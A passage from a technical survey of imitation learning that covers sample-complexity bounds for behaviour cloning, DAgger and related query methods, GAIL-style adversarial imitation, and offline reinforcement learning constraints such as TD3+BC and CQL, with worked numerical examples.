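Foster and colleagues give the following rates for the gap, leaving out constants and smaller terms:

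| Rewards | Deterministic teacher, shared parameters | Deterministic teacher, separate policy for each step | Random teacher, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most R, whatever the horizon | R log B / n | HR log b / n | R √(log B / n) |
| Up to 1 per decision (R = H) | H log B / n | H² log b / n | H √(log B / n) |

In the bottom row, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed gap grows with H in the first column and with H² in the other two. For separate policies, asking the teacher during practice still helps, because a version of DAgger replaces one factor of H with μ. For random teachers, H² is unavoidable in the worst case even if the learner can ask the teacher during practice, but it falls to H if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount. The square root also means that halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations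 instead of twice as many.

The older bound also still holds when the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy. If even the best available policy disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of decisions, cloning by minimising the number of disagreements can leave a gap of order RHε, however much data is used.

With shared parameters and a deterministic teacher, DAgger's advantage disappears in the worst case. Foster and colleagues constructed tasks with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where no method can get the gap below order H/n, even if it can query the teacher and μ is only 1.

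### Tests with horizons from 50 to 500

Foster and colleagues checked the result on tasks whose length they could change without making them harder. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots down enemies. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 and rescaled the rewards to keep the teacher's average return at 1. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap in Walker2d was largely independent of the horizon. In Beamrider it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because longer episodes contain more recorded decisions.

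The results were less clear-cut in two other tasks. The gap grew with the length of the task when a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and it grew slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute both effects to the teacher's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer. To support this, they estimated the policy's complexity roughly from the size of the teacher network's weights. The estimate rose steeply for the brackets and only a little for the driving game.

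These experiments were designed to satisfy the theorem's conditions. The teachers were neural networks, the learners shared their architecture, and in Walker2d and Beamrider the researchers made the teachers deterministic. Human teachers vary their actions, and a given network may not be able to represent a person's policy. The table's third column and the bound for imperfect representation therefore apply better to human demonstrations than the first column does.

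### Paying the teacher by the answer

The comparison between cloning and DAgger changes if we count the states the teacher labels instead of the episodes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analysed the Stagger algorithm, which runs the current policy, picks one random state from the episode, has the teacher label it with an action and updates the policy before running it again. Labelling a whole episode at once is less efficient, because the teacher labels many states from the same policy before the learner can use any of the labels.

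For a deterministic teacher among the learner's B policies, N such answers give a gap of order μH log B / N. If each answer costs C times as much as one recorded decision in an ordinary demonstration, the same budget buys CN/H complete demonstrations, for which the bound of Foster and colleagues is of order RH log B / (CN). Stagger therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. In a task of 1,000 decisions with up to 1 reward each, where a mistake loses at most 10 reward, an answer can cost many times as much as a demonstrated decision and still be worth buying.

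Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 decisions each. Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. The teachers were again neural networks, which can label any state instantly. People may find this harder, and Li and Zhang mention that labels added after the fact can be inconsistent. The value of C for human teachers therefore remains an open question.

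Demonstrations and questions can also complement each other. In an example that Li and Zhang constructed, the teacher normally walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal, and sometimes moves to a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the teacher never visits, so a learner trained by cloning never sees how to leave it. A learner that relies on questions keeps falling off the cliff before it has asked about enough of the edge. A learner that starts with demonstrations of the edge and then asks about the rest area matches the teacher, and needs much less total effort from the teacher than either method alone.

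### Learners too small to represent the teacher's policy

Foster and colleagues left open how much a learner can gain by questioning the teacher when it cannot copy the teacher's policy exactly. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that the learner may not need to represent the teacher's policy if it can represent the teacher's Q-values, which are sometimes much simpler. For example, a teacher may choose between equally good actions in a complicated way, or react to irrelevant details of a camera image. Cloning tries to reproduce this behavior even though it does not affect the return.

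Their algorithm, OVI, uses the fact that the gap equals a sum over time steps. Each term is the average difference in the teacher's Q-value between the teacher's action and the learner's action, in the states that the learner reaches. The learner doesn't know these Q-values and never sees a reward, but it has a set of candidate Q-functions that includes the right one. OVI trains a policy for one time step after another:

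1. The policies already trained for the earlier steps run in the environment and reach a collection of states, and the teacher labels each state with an action.
2. The algorithm finds the candidate Q-function under which the teacher's actions look best compared with the learner's.
3. The learner's policy shifts probability towards the actions that this Q-function rates highly.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the algorithm averages the resulting policies and moves on to the next time step.

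When no candidate gives the teacher a large advantage, the true Q-function doesn't either, so the gap is small. The number of labels in the guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate Q-functions and not on the complexity of the teacher's policy. But it also grows with H⁵ and 1/ε⁴ for a target gap of ε, which makes it very large. A variant of the algorithm reduces these factors to H³ and 1/ε². The theorem shows that such learning is possible with a manageable set of Q-functions, but it is a poor guide to how many labels a real task would need.

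Viano and colleagues also proved that recorded demonstrations cannot replace questions to the expert. They constructed tasks with only two decisions and two candidate Q-functions, in which the number of demonstrations needed by any method that learns from demonstrations alone is proportional to the number of states divided by ε.

In an even smaller example, with three states, any offline learner that builds its policy only from candidate Q-functions fails, even with unlimited demonstrations. Suppose two first moves are equally good for the teacher, who always picks the same one. Because the two moves have equal Q-values, a policy based on those values chooses each half the time. Half its episodes then reach a state that no demonstration contains, and if it guesses between two moves there, it fails in a quarter of all episodes. In the larger construction, one question in a state that the teacher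 never visits is enough for OVI to succeed.

In experiments on four standard control tasks, the teacher's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had 2 to 64 units. Each method used ten demonstrations or ten rounds of questions. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the network shrank. OVI had the best overall results at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these results.

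In a separate artificial task, OVI approached the teacher's return faster than DAgger did. However, DAgger's behaviour steadily became more like the teacher's, measured by total variation over whole episodes, while OVI's came no closer.

### Continuous actions

The bounds that count disagreements work for chess moves or words, where a learner can match the teacher exactly. With forces, even a tiny difference counts as a disagreement, such as when the teacher applies 10 newtons and the learner applies 10.01. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which the learner's average error after n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, yet the learner is expected to disagree with the teacher everywhere, however large n is. Bounds for continuous actions therefore need to address whether small differences stay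 small.

Copying errors can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, H, even in *stable* systems, where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially both when nobody acts and when the teacher is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in some stable tasks, a smooth, deterministic clone has an error in use of at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 decisions, 1.05ᴴ is about 131. If the training error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, each additional 100 decisions therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee by about 131. In systems that are unstable without the teacher's control, the factor can be 2ᴴ, whatever policy is chosen.

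The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning that produces policies of this kind, because it holds however the learner uses the recordings. It does not apply to adversarial imitation, where the learner practises in the environment.

A one-dimensional example shows the source of the problem. Suppose a system multiplies its position x by either 1.1 or −1.1 at every step and then adds the action. The teacher knows the sign and cancels the movement, so the recordings stay at zero and can't be used to tell the two systems apart. A clone that responds to x with k × x multiplies the position by 1.1 + k in one system and by −1.1 + k in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors is at least 1.1 in size, so an initial error of 0.01 can exceed 1 within 49 steps. This toy system is unstable without control. The harder part of the proof was constructing pairs of stable systems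 with the same property, where copying the teacher in the recorded states forces the clone to destabilise one of the two.

These are worst cases. The Walker2d clones that Foster and colleagues trained also had continuous actions, but their gap did not grow noticeably up to 500 decisions. On the stable system from the proof, however, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a standard clone's error when deployed rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies that chose one action at a time.

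One remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable without corrections from the policy. During a chunk, the policy cannot react to its errors and so cannot amplify them, and the system's stability makes them fade. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

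In systems that are unstable when left alone, the demonstrations have to change. The researchers' second remedy is to add random noise to the teacher's actions during some demonstrations and record the actions the teacher chooses in the resulting states. The noise pushes the system off its usual path, most importantly in the directions in which a clone's errors would grow, and the teacher's next actions show how to return. They proved that, if the system is stable under the teacher's control, this method can prevent errors from growing exponentially and does not need the repeated rounds of questions that DAgger requires. On a simulated running task, enough noise improved cloning about as much as the methods with repeated rounds did.

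## Adversarial imitation: the theory and its tests in simulation

DAgger limits compounding errors by asking the teacher what to do in the states the learner reaches. Adversarial imitation instead limits them by having the learner practice, with a classifier's score as the reward. The original method, Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), can work from a handful of demonstrations but needs millions of practice steps.

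### The loop and what it minimises

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the program records its state-action pairs.
2. The classifier, a neural network D, trains on these pairs and the teacher's. D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the teacher.
3. Each of the learner's pairs earns a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)), which rises as the pair looks more like the teacher's.
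4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total of these rewards.

For the last step, Ho and Ermon used an algorithm called TRPO, which limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one so that a noisy estimate cannot change the policy too much. The whole loop looks for a solution to

min over π, max over D: E_teacher[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λ × entropy(π)

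The last term is an optional bonus for randomness, and Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks.

For a fixed policy, the best possible classifier outputs d_T / (d_T + d_π), where d_T and d_π are the teacher's and the learner's occupancies of the pair. With this classifier, the first two terms equal the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the occupancies, minus the constant 2 log 2. The divergence is

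JS(p, q) = KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

It is zero only when p and q are equal, and it never exceeds 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

At the rim of the socket, for example, the teacher tilts the plug 70% of the time and the learner 90%. If we treat this as a single decision, D is 0.7/1.6 ≈ 0.44 for tilting and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for pushing. The rewards are 0.58 and 1.39, so the learner starts to push more often, even though pushing succeeds less often. Once it tilts 70% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both actions, so the rewards no longer favor either one.

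Exactly matching a finite set of recordings would be undesirable, because the learner would have to avoid every state that happens to be missing from them. A neural network usually gives similar scores to similar pairs, so the learner can also earn reward near the recorded states.

### Why errors stay small and the teacher remains the target

If a car drifts towards the edge of its lane, where the teacher never drives, the drift appears in the next batch of practice data. The classifier learns to recognise it, and the reward for it falls. The policy update takes later rewards into account, so it also discourages the steering that caused the drift. Ho and Ermon note that their learner has to find better actions by random exploration, whereas DAgger can get them from the teacher.

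A short calculation shows the effect on the return. If each decision earns between 0 and 1, and the learner's occupancy, measured as a share of decisions, is within total variation v of the teacher's, then

|J(teacher) − J(learner)| ≤ H × v

This grows with H rather than H². With 100 decisions and v = 0.01, the learner loses at most 1 unit of reward. The earlier clone, which made mistakes in 1% of the teacher's states and never recovered, lost 37. But a 1% difference in occupancy is much harder to achieve than a 1% error rate in the teacher's states. That clone spent 37% of its time out of the lane, so its occupancy differed from the teacher's by at least 0.37.

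The inequality also limits how far the learner can outperform the teacher. Because return is linear in occupancy, equal occupancies give equal returns, and a learner whose occupancy is close to the teacher's can do only slightly better. Methods designed to exceed the teacher by more have to change the objective, for instance by adding an exploration bonus.

### GAIL against cloning

Ho and Ermon compared the two methods on nine simulated control tasks. The teachers were neural networks they had trained with TRPO on the true reward. The table gives average returns on five of the tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target, and in the others a simulated body learns to move forward.

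| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
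| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL did far better than cloning on the locomotion tasks, especially with few demonstrations. Cloning did better on Reacher, where GAIL with four demonstrations scored below a random policy (−43.2). Some scores are noisy. On a two-legged walking task, for example, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25.

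The design of the experiment also favoured GAIL. Ho and Ermon kept only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration, roughly one step in twenty. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this thinning was meant to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full recordings. A person who demonstrates a task four times produces every step, including the discarded ones, so the table overstates how much human effort GAIL saves.

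GAIL also needed a lot of practice, with 10 million steps on Reacher, 75 million on Humanoid and 25 million on each of the other tasks in the table. At the connector robot's rate of 20 decisions per second, 25 million steps would take two weeks without a break. GAIL removed the need to write a reward function, but Ho and Ermon say the amount of practice was comparable to what TRPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, needed to train the teachers from the true reward.

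### Cutting the practice time

GAIL uses each batch of practice for one policy update and then discards it. Kostrikov and colleagues instead stored every step and trained on the stored steps repeatedly, recalculating their rewards with the latest classifier. In principle, the stored data should be reweighted, because otherwise the method compares the teacher with a mixture of all the learner's past policies instead of the current one. The method worked without this correction and cut practice by a factor of ten on average. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2019) presents a similar method that needed one or two orders of magnitude fewer steps than GAIL on five tasks, though training generally took longer.

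Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would also reduce the amount of practice needed. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* as one of more than 50 design choices, training over 500,000 agents in total. Starting from a clone helped very little in most tasks, because the classifier and the value network start out untrained and their early signals quickly spoil the cloned policy.

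Learning a model of the environment and planning with it further reduces the number of steps needed. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this with 64 demonstrations per task. Their method needed about 60,000 steps on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on Humanoid, 29% to 41% of what a recent method without a model needed. On Humanoid it scored 5,816, close to the teacher's 5,885, while GAIL scored 1,614 and cloning 343. These step counts are hundreds of times lower than the 2016 counts, although the teachers and the numbers of demonstrations differ.

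### How many demonstrations the theory requires

Li and colleagues also proved how many demonstrations their method needs and compared the result with the cloning rates of Foster and colleagues. The total reward of an episode is at most 1, ε is the target gap and σ² is the variance of the return. Cloning chooses among B candidate policies, and the adversarial method considers M candidate reward functions. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the numbers of demonstrations are:

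| Teacher | Environment | Cloning | Model-based adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random or deterministic | σ² log B / ε² | σ² log M / ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | log B / ε | σ² log M / ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log B / ε | log M / ε |

Cloning has the advantage in the middle row, where the teacher always takes the same action in a given state but the environment is unpredictable. Cloning only requires observing the teacher's action in each state, which randomness in the environment doesn't change. The adversarial method has to estimate how much the teacher earns under each candidate reward, and randomness makes that estimate less precise. If a teacher always tilts the plug and succeeds 80% of the time, one episode is enough to show that it tilts the plug. Estimating its success rate with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,600 episodes, because the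 variance is 0.16.

Adversarial imitation can still need fewer demonstrations than cloning if there are far fewer plausible rewards than plausible policies. With σ² = 0.16 and ε = 0.01, the middle row gives 100 log B for cloning and 1,600 log M for the adversarial method, so log B would have to be more than 16 times log M for the adversarial method to need fewer. With ε = 0.1, the ratio would only have to exceed 1.6. With a single candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

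Li and colleagues argue that rewards are usually simpler than policies. In one of their tasks, halving the width of the reward network barely changed the score (4,170 to 4,110), while cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 lowered it to 705. This supports their argument only indirectly, because the test concerns the network size that trains well, not the number of demonstrations needed to choose the right reward or policy.

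This approach again requires practice, and the amount grows roughly as σ²/ε² multiplied by the complexity of the environment model. Li and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no imitation method can avoid this dependence on ε when demonstrations are very scarce.

The middle row applies to one algorithm and is not a limit on all adversarial methods. Li and colleagues list an earlier algorithm, by Xu and colleagues, for deterministic teachers in environments with a finite number of states, S. It needs about √H × S/ε demonstrations, compared with H × S/ε for cloning.

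### Rewards that depend on when the episode ends

GAIL's reward is one of several that researchers have derived from different divergences. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare four, where ℓ stands for log D − log(1 − D):

| Method | Reward | Divergence it reduces | Sign of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon | Always positive |
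| AIRL | ℓ | KL(learner‖teacher) | Either |
| FAIRL | −ℓ × exp(ℓ) | KL(teacher‖learner) | Either |
| GAIL-heuristic | log D | One without a common name | Always negative |

The link between reward and divergence holds only if all episodes have the same length. When an episode can end early, most implementations give the learner zero reward after it ends. An always-positive reward then encourages the learner to prolong the episode, and an always-negative reward encourages it to end the episode early.

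Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, which could be a plug away from the socket, at the socket and inserted. The teacher moves to the socket and inserts the plug, while the learner reaches the socket, backs away and returns before inserting it. The best classifier for these two behaviours gives rewards of 0.69 for approaching, 0 for backing away and 1.10 for inserting. With γ = 0.99, the teacher's direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the classifier's reward favours the detour.

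The bias can also help. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier on Hopper with a constant output of 0.5, which rewards every step equally and contains no information about the teacher. The learner still reached about a third of the teacher's score and beat cloning, because falling ends the episode and staying upright earns more reward. This effect may explain some of GAIL's advantage on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early, so GAIL's large lead there is better evidence that it learns from the demonstrations.

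Their remedy is to add an *absorbing state*, which the program enters when an episode ends and never leaves. This artificial state appears in both the teacher's and the learner's data, so the classifier learns a reward for it. Once the two behaviours match, every step earns 0.69, including those after the episode ends, so the learner gains nothing by delaying the end. In two simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, GAIL's reward failed completely without the absorbing state, even with 600 demonstrations, while the full method learned quickly. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the effect on a larger scale. GAIL's reward had a clear advantage in tasks with variable episode lengths, but the advantage disappeared when they added the absorbing state.

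### Unstable training

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed, but in adversarial imitation it changes every time the classifier trains. If the classifier becomes too accurate, it gives nearly all of the learner's actions a reward close to zero, and the learner cannot use the rewards to identify improvements.

The usual remedy is to restrict the classifier. A *gradient penalty*, for example, discourages outputs that change sharply with small changes in the input, and *spectral normalisation* limits this sensitivity by constraining the network's weights. Orsini and colleagues found spectral normalisation best overall, but standard supervised-learning methods, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did nearly as well. The four easiest tasks needed no such restriction. Without one, the classifier worked best with a learning rate at least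 a hundred times lower than the policy's.

Chirra and colleagues changed the shape of the reward instead. During training, many of the learner's pairs had ℓ between −1 and 0, and values near −2 were typical of random behaviour. GAIL's reward at ℓ = −2 is still 18% of its value at a perfect match, so nearly random behaviour earns a noticeable amount. They had a language model propose new reward formulas, trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a simplified version of Space Invaders, and kept those that brought the learner's behaviour closest to the teacher's. The winner was

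reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

At ℓ = −2 the new reward is less than 1% of its value at a match. It raised returns by 12.5% over GAIL in the game used for the search and had the best average score on two sets of other tasks. The improvement depends on the rest of the set-up. In a comparison that left the classifier unrestricted or restricted it in one of four ways, the new reward beat GAIL's in three of the five cases and lost in two. The formula doesn't correspond to a valid divergence, so no theorem guarantees that the learner will match the teacher. Because the reward is always positive, it still favours long episodes unless the program adds an absorbing state.

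### Classifiers that learn irrelevant differences

A classifier can use any difference between the two sets of data, even one that doesn't matter for the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. When they added two irrelevant blocks to a task of lifting a red block, the classifier memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It could then recognise the teacher's episodes perfectly from these positions alone, and its reward became useless. To confirm the cause, they started the learner's practice episodes from the same block positions as the demonstrations, and performance improved greatly.

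The problem gets worse as the learner improves, because its behaviour resembles the teacher's and only irrelevant differences remain. Żołna and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to stop a practice episode soon after the learner starts to succeed, so that success stays more common in the teacher's data than in the learner's. The other uses the first ten images of each episode, which show the scene before anyone has done much. If the classifier can distinguish the teacher's early images from the learner's, it must be using something irrelevant, so the training procedure penalises it.

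With early stopping alone, the learner scored about 165 out of 200 on plain lifting but only about 30 with the extra blocks. With both remedies, it scored about 155 on plain lifting and 180 with the extra blocks. The combined method, TRAIL, reached the teacher's level on plain lifting, two stacking tasks and one insertion task, whereas cloning solved only the lifting, and only partly. Reinforcement learning with the true reward and the same demonstrations also solved only the lifting, probably because that reward arrives only on success, while the classifier gives feedback at every step. TRAIL requires the designer to find data in which only irrelevant things differ. Early images show differences in camera or block position, but not differences that first appear halfway through the task.

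### Human demonstrations

Most of these experiments used demonstrations from trained networks, which Orsini and colleagues found to be a poor substitute for human ones. In their simulated tasks of opening a door and hammering a nail, AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from a network, and GAIL's with human ones. With human demonstrations, it also helped to use a smaller, more restricted classifier and to give it the states without the actions.

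People pause to think, work at varying speeds and decide for themselves when a task is finished. The learner's episodes in these tests had a fixed length, so it could not reproduce the human occupancy exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect this explains the difference between the rewards. The KL divergence that AIRL minimizes becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state that the teacher never visits, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimizes stays finite. They tested only two tasks, so they draw no general conclusion about which reward suits human teachers, but they warn that methods tuned on artificial demonstrations may perform poorly on human ones.

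## How offline reinforcement learning is kept close to its data

Unlike adversarial imitation, an offline learner cannot find its errors by trying actions in the environment, so if it overestimates the value of an action missing from its data, it gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Constraining it to stay close to the data reduces this risk. A tighter constraint brings the learned policy closer to a copy of the recorded behaviour, which limits both error and improvement.

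### How one untried action spoils the values

The recursion for Q-values given earlier averages over the next action that a particular policy would take. *Q-learning*, which searches for the best policy, uses the highest value instead:

Q(s, a) ← reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

Here s′ is the next state. The maximum includes actions that nobody tried in s′, and the Q-network can only extrapolate their values from similar cases.

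Suppose a robot arm starts with the plug away from the socket. A careful approach seats the plug 70% of the time and otherwise ends the attempt, while a hasty approach always lands on the rim. At the rim, tilting the plug succeeds half the time. Twisting it never works, but nobody recorded a twist, and the network guesses a value of 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| State | Action | In the data? | True value | Estimate |
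|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the socket | Careful approach | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Away from the socket | Hasty approach | Yes | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| At the rim | Tilt | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At the rim | Twist | No | 0 | 0.90 |

The hasty approach should be worth 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, but the update uses the estimated value of the twist and gives 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. The learned policy therefore approaches hastily, twists and never succeeds, although the recordings contain a way to succeed 70% of the time. The bad guess about the rim also changes the choice in a state where the data cover both actions. An arm that could practise would try the twist a few times and lower its estimated value.

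Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. Even if the guesses are not too high on average, taking the maximum selects ones that are. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the guesses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest guess averages about 0.46.

The error can also grow with each update. Suppose waiting is the only recorded action in some position, it leaves the position unchanged and earns no reward, and the network's estimate for an untried action is always 20% higher than for waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, each update multiplies the estimate for waiting by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so a positive estimate is about 47 times as large after 50 updates.

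Missing actions are the main cause but not the only one. If both recorded pushes happened to succeed, pushing appears to work every time. The network also trains mostly on common state-action pairs, so its estimates may be poor for rare pairs that the new policy favours.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper with DDPG, an algorithm that trains a Q-network together with a policy that maximises it. They trained offline DDPG agents on three datasets: a million steps from an agent that explored with a lot of random noise, the steps of another DDPG agent as it learned, and a million steps from a trained expert. All the offline agents did much worse than the agents that had collected the data. The second dataset gives the clearest evidence, because both agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one of them had chosen the actions. The offline agent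 was worse in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes a similar failure in Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the single policy that supplied their data. A high estimated value also doesn't mean that a policy performs well. In Jeen's maze experiments in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the estimates rose as the datasets became smaller and lower in quality, while the actual returns were low.

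*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual remedies into three kinds. A *density constraint* keeps the learned policy's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy. A *support constraint* allows any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than negligible probability. A *sample constraint* restricts value calculations to actions in the dataset.

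### The best policy under a KL penalty

A density constraint requires that

D(π, π_b) ≤ ε

where π_b is the behaviour policy and D is a measure of distance such as total variation or KL divergence. Many methods subtract a penalty instead of setting a fixed limit. For a single decision with a KL penalty, the policy has to maximise

Σ π(a) × r(a) − λ × KL(π‖π_ref)

where the reference policy π_ref is the behaviour policy or a clone of it. The solution is

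π\*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/λ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To prove that this is the best policy, take the logarithm of the solution and solve for the reward:

r(a) = λ × log(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + λ × log Z

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ × log Z − λ × KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. In tasks with many decisions, the Q-value replaces the reward. The same formula describes the effect of the KL penalty in language-model training.

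Suppose that one move is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and the recordings contain the good move 10% of the time. A clone earns 0.1. Under the penalty, the policy chooses the good move with probability

0.1 × exp(1/λ) / (0.1 × exp(1/λ) + 0.9)

which is about 0.23 for λ = 1, 0.45 for λ = 0.5 and 0.94 for λ = 0.2. A clone with a low temperature would do the opposite and drop the good move if some worthless move were more common. The reward allows the learner to favour a good action that most teachers don't take.

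The result still depends on the data. If only one recorded move in a thousand is good, the policy chooses it with probability 0.13 at λ = 0.2, compared with 0.94 before. If the reference policy gives the good move a probability of zero, the probability stays zero for every positive λ.

### How far a density constraint lets the return rise

Mao and colleagues proved an upper bound on the return under a density constraint. If the total variation between the learned policy and the behaviour policy is at most v in every state, and each reward lies between 0 and R_max, then

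return ≤ behaviour policy's return + 2 × R_max × v / (1 − γ)²

A KL divergence of at most 2v², in either order, gives the same bound.

For a single decision, a total variation of 0.05 means that no action's probability can rise by more than 0.05. The probability of the good move, and with it the return, can therefore rise from 0.1 to at most 0.15. The general formula with γ = 0 gives a looser limit of 0.20, because it adds the probability that the good move gains to the probability that the other moves lose.

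The formula becomes very loose over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100, but at v = 0.05 the formula allows an improvement of 1,000. It rules out improvements only when v is below 0.005. The squared factor arises the same way as the H² in the older cloning bound.

This looseness partly reflects the way small changes can add up over many decisions. Suppose a task takes 100 decisions, one mistake ruins it, and the behaviour policy makes each decision correctly 95% of the time. The behaviour policy then succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. A policy that is always correct succeeds every time, although its total variation distance from the behaviour policy is only 0.05 per decision.

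Mao and colleagues conclude that poor overall data can limit the learner's performance even when the dataset includes the best behaviour. The bound establishes this for short tasks and very tight constraints, but the evidence for long tasks has to come from experiments.

### Two density constraints: TD3+BC and CQL

TD3+BC adds a cloning term to TD3, an existing algorithm for continuous actions. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, see no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance over another, so they chose the squared error for its simplicity. Training works as follows:

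1. Rescale every feature of the states to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset.
2. Draw a batch of recorded decisions, each with its state, action, reward and next state.
3. Train two Q-networks towards the reward plus γ times the value of the policy's action in the next state, using the lower of the two networks' estimates.
4. Adjust the policy π, which gives one action per state, to increase the batch average of w × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where a is the recorded action.
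5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

The weight w balances reward against imitation. Fujimoto and Gu set it to α divided by the average size of the Q-values, with α = 2.5. Without this division, multiplying all the rewards by 100 would make the cloning term almost irrelevant.

Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the recorded action is 0.2, the average Q-value is 10, and the estimated value rises by 2 for each unit of action. The policy then settles on 0.2 + w, which is 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 when α is 1, 2.5 and 4. In the experiments, α = 2 and α = 3 worked about equally well, but performance fell on some tasks at α = 1, where imitation dominates, and at α = 4, where the Q-values dominate. Without the cloning term, the algorithm did poorly on most datasets.

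The squared error has the same weakness here as in cloning. When recorded movements go both left and right, it pulls the policy towards the middle. Mao and colleagues point out that methods of this type therefore cannot guarantee that the policy's action is close to a recorded one.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) acts on the values and needs no cloning term. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-network to minimise

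c × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q-value of the recorded actions ] + ½ × (Q(s, a) − target)²

The sum covers all actions, the target is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The program alternates between this update and one that shifts the policy towards actions with high Q-values. Levine and colleagues explain that the largest Q-value dominates the logarithm, so the penalty mostly lowers that value. The subtracted average counteracts the penalty for the recorded actions by raising their Q-values.

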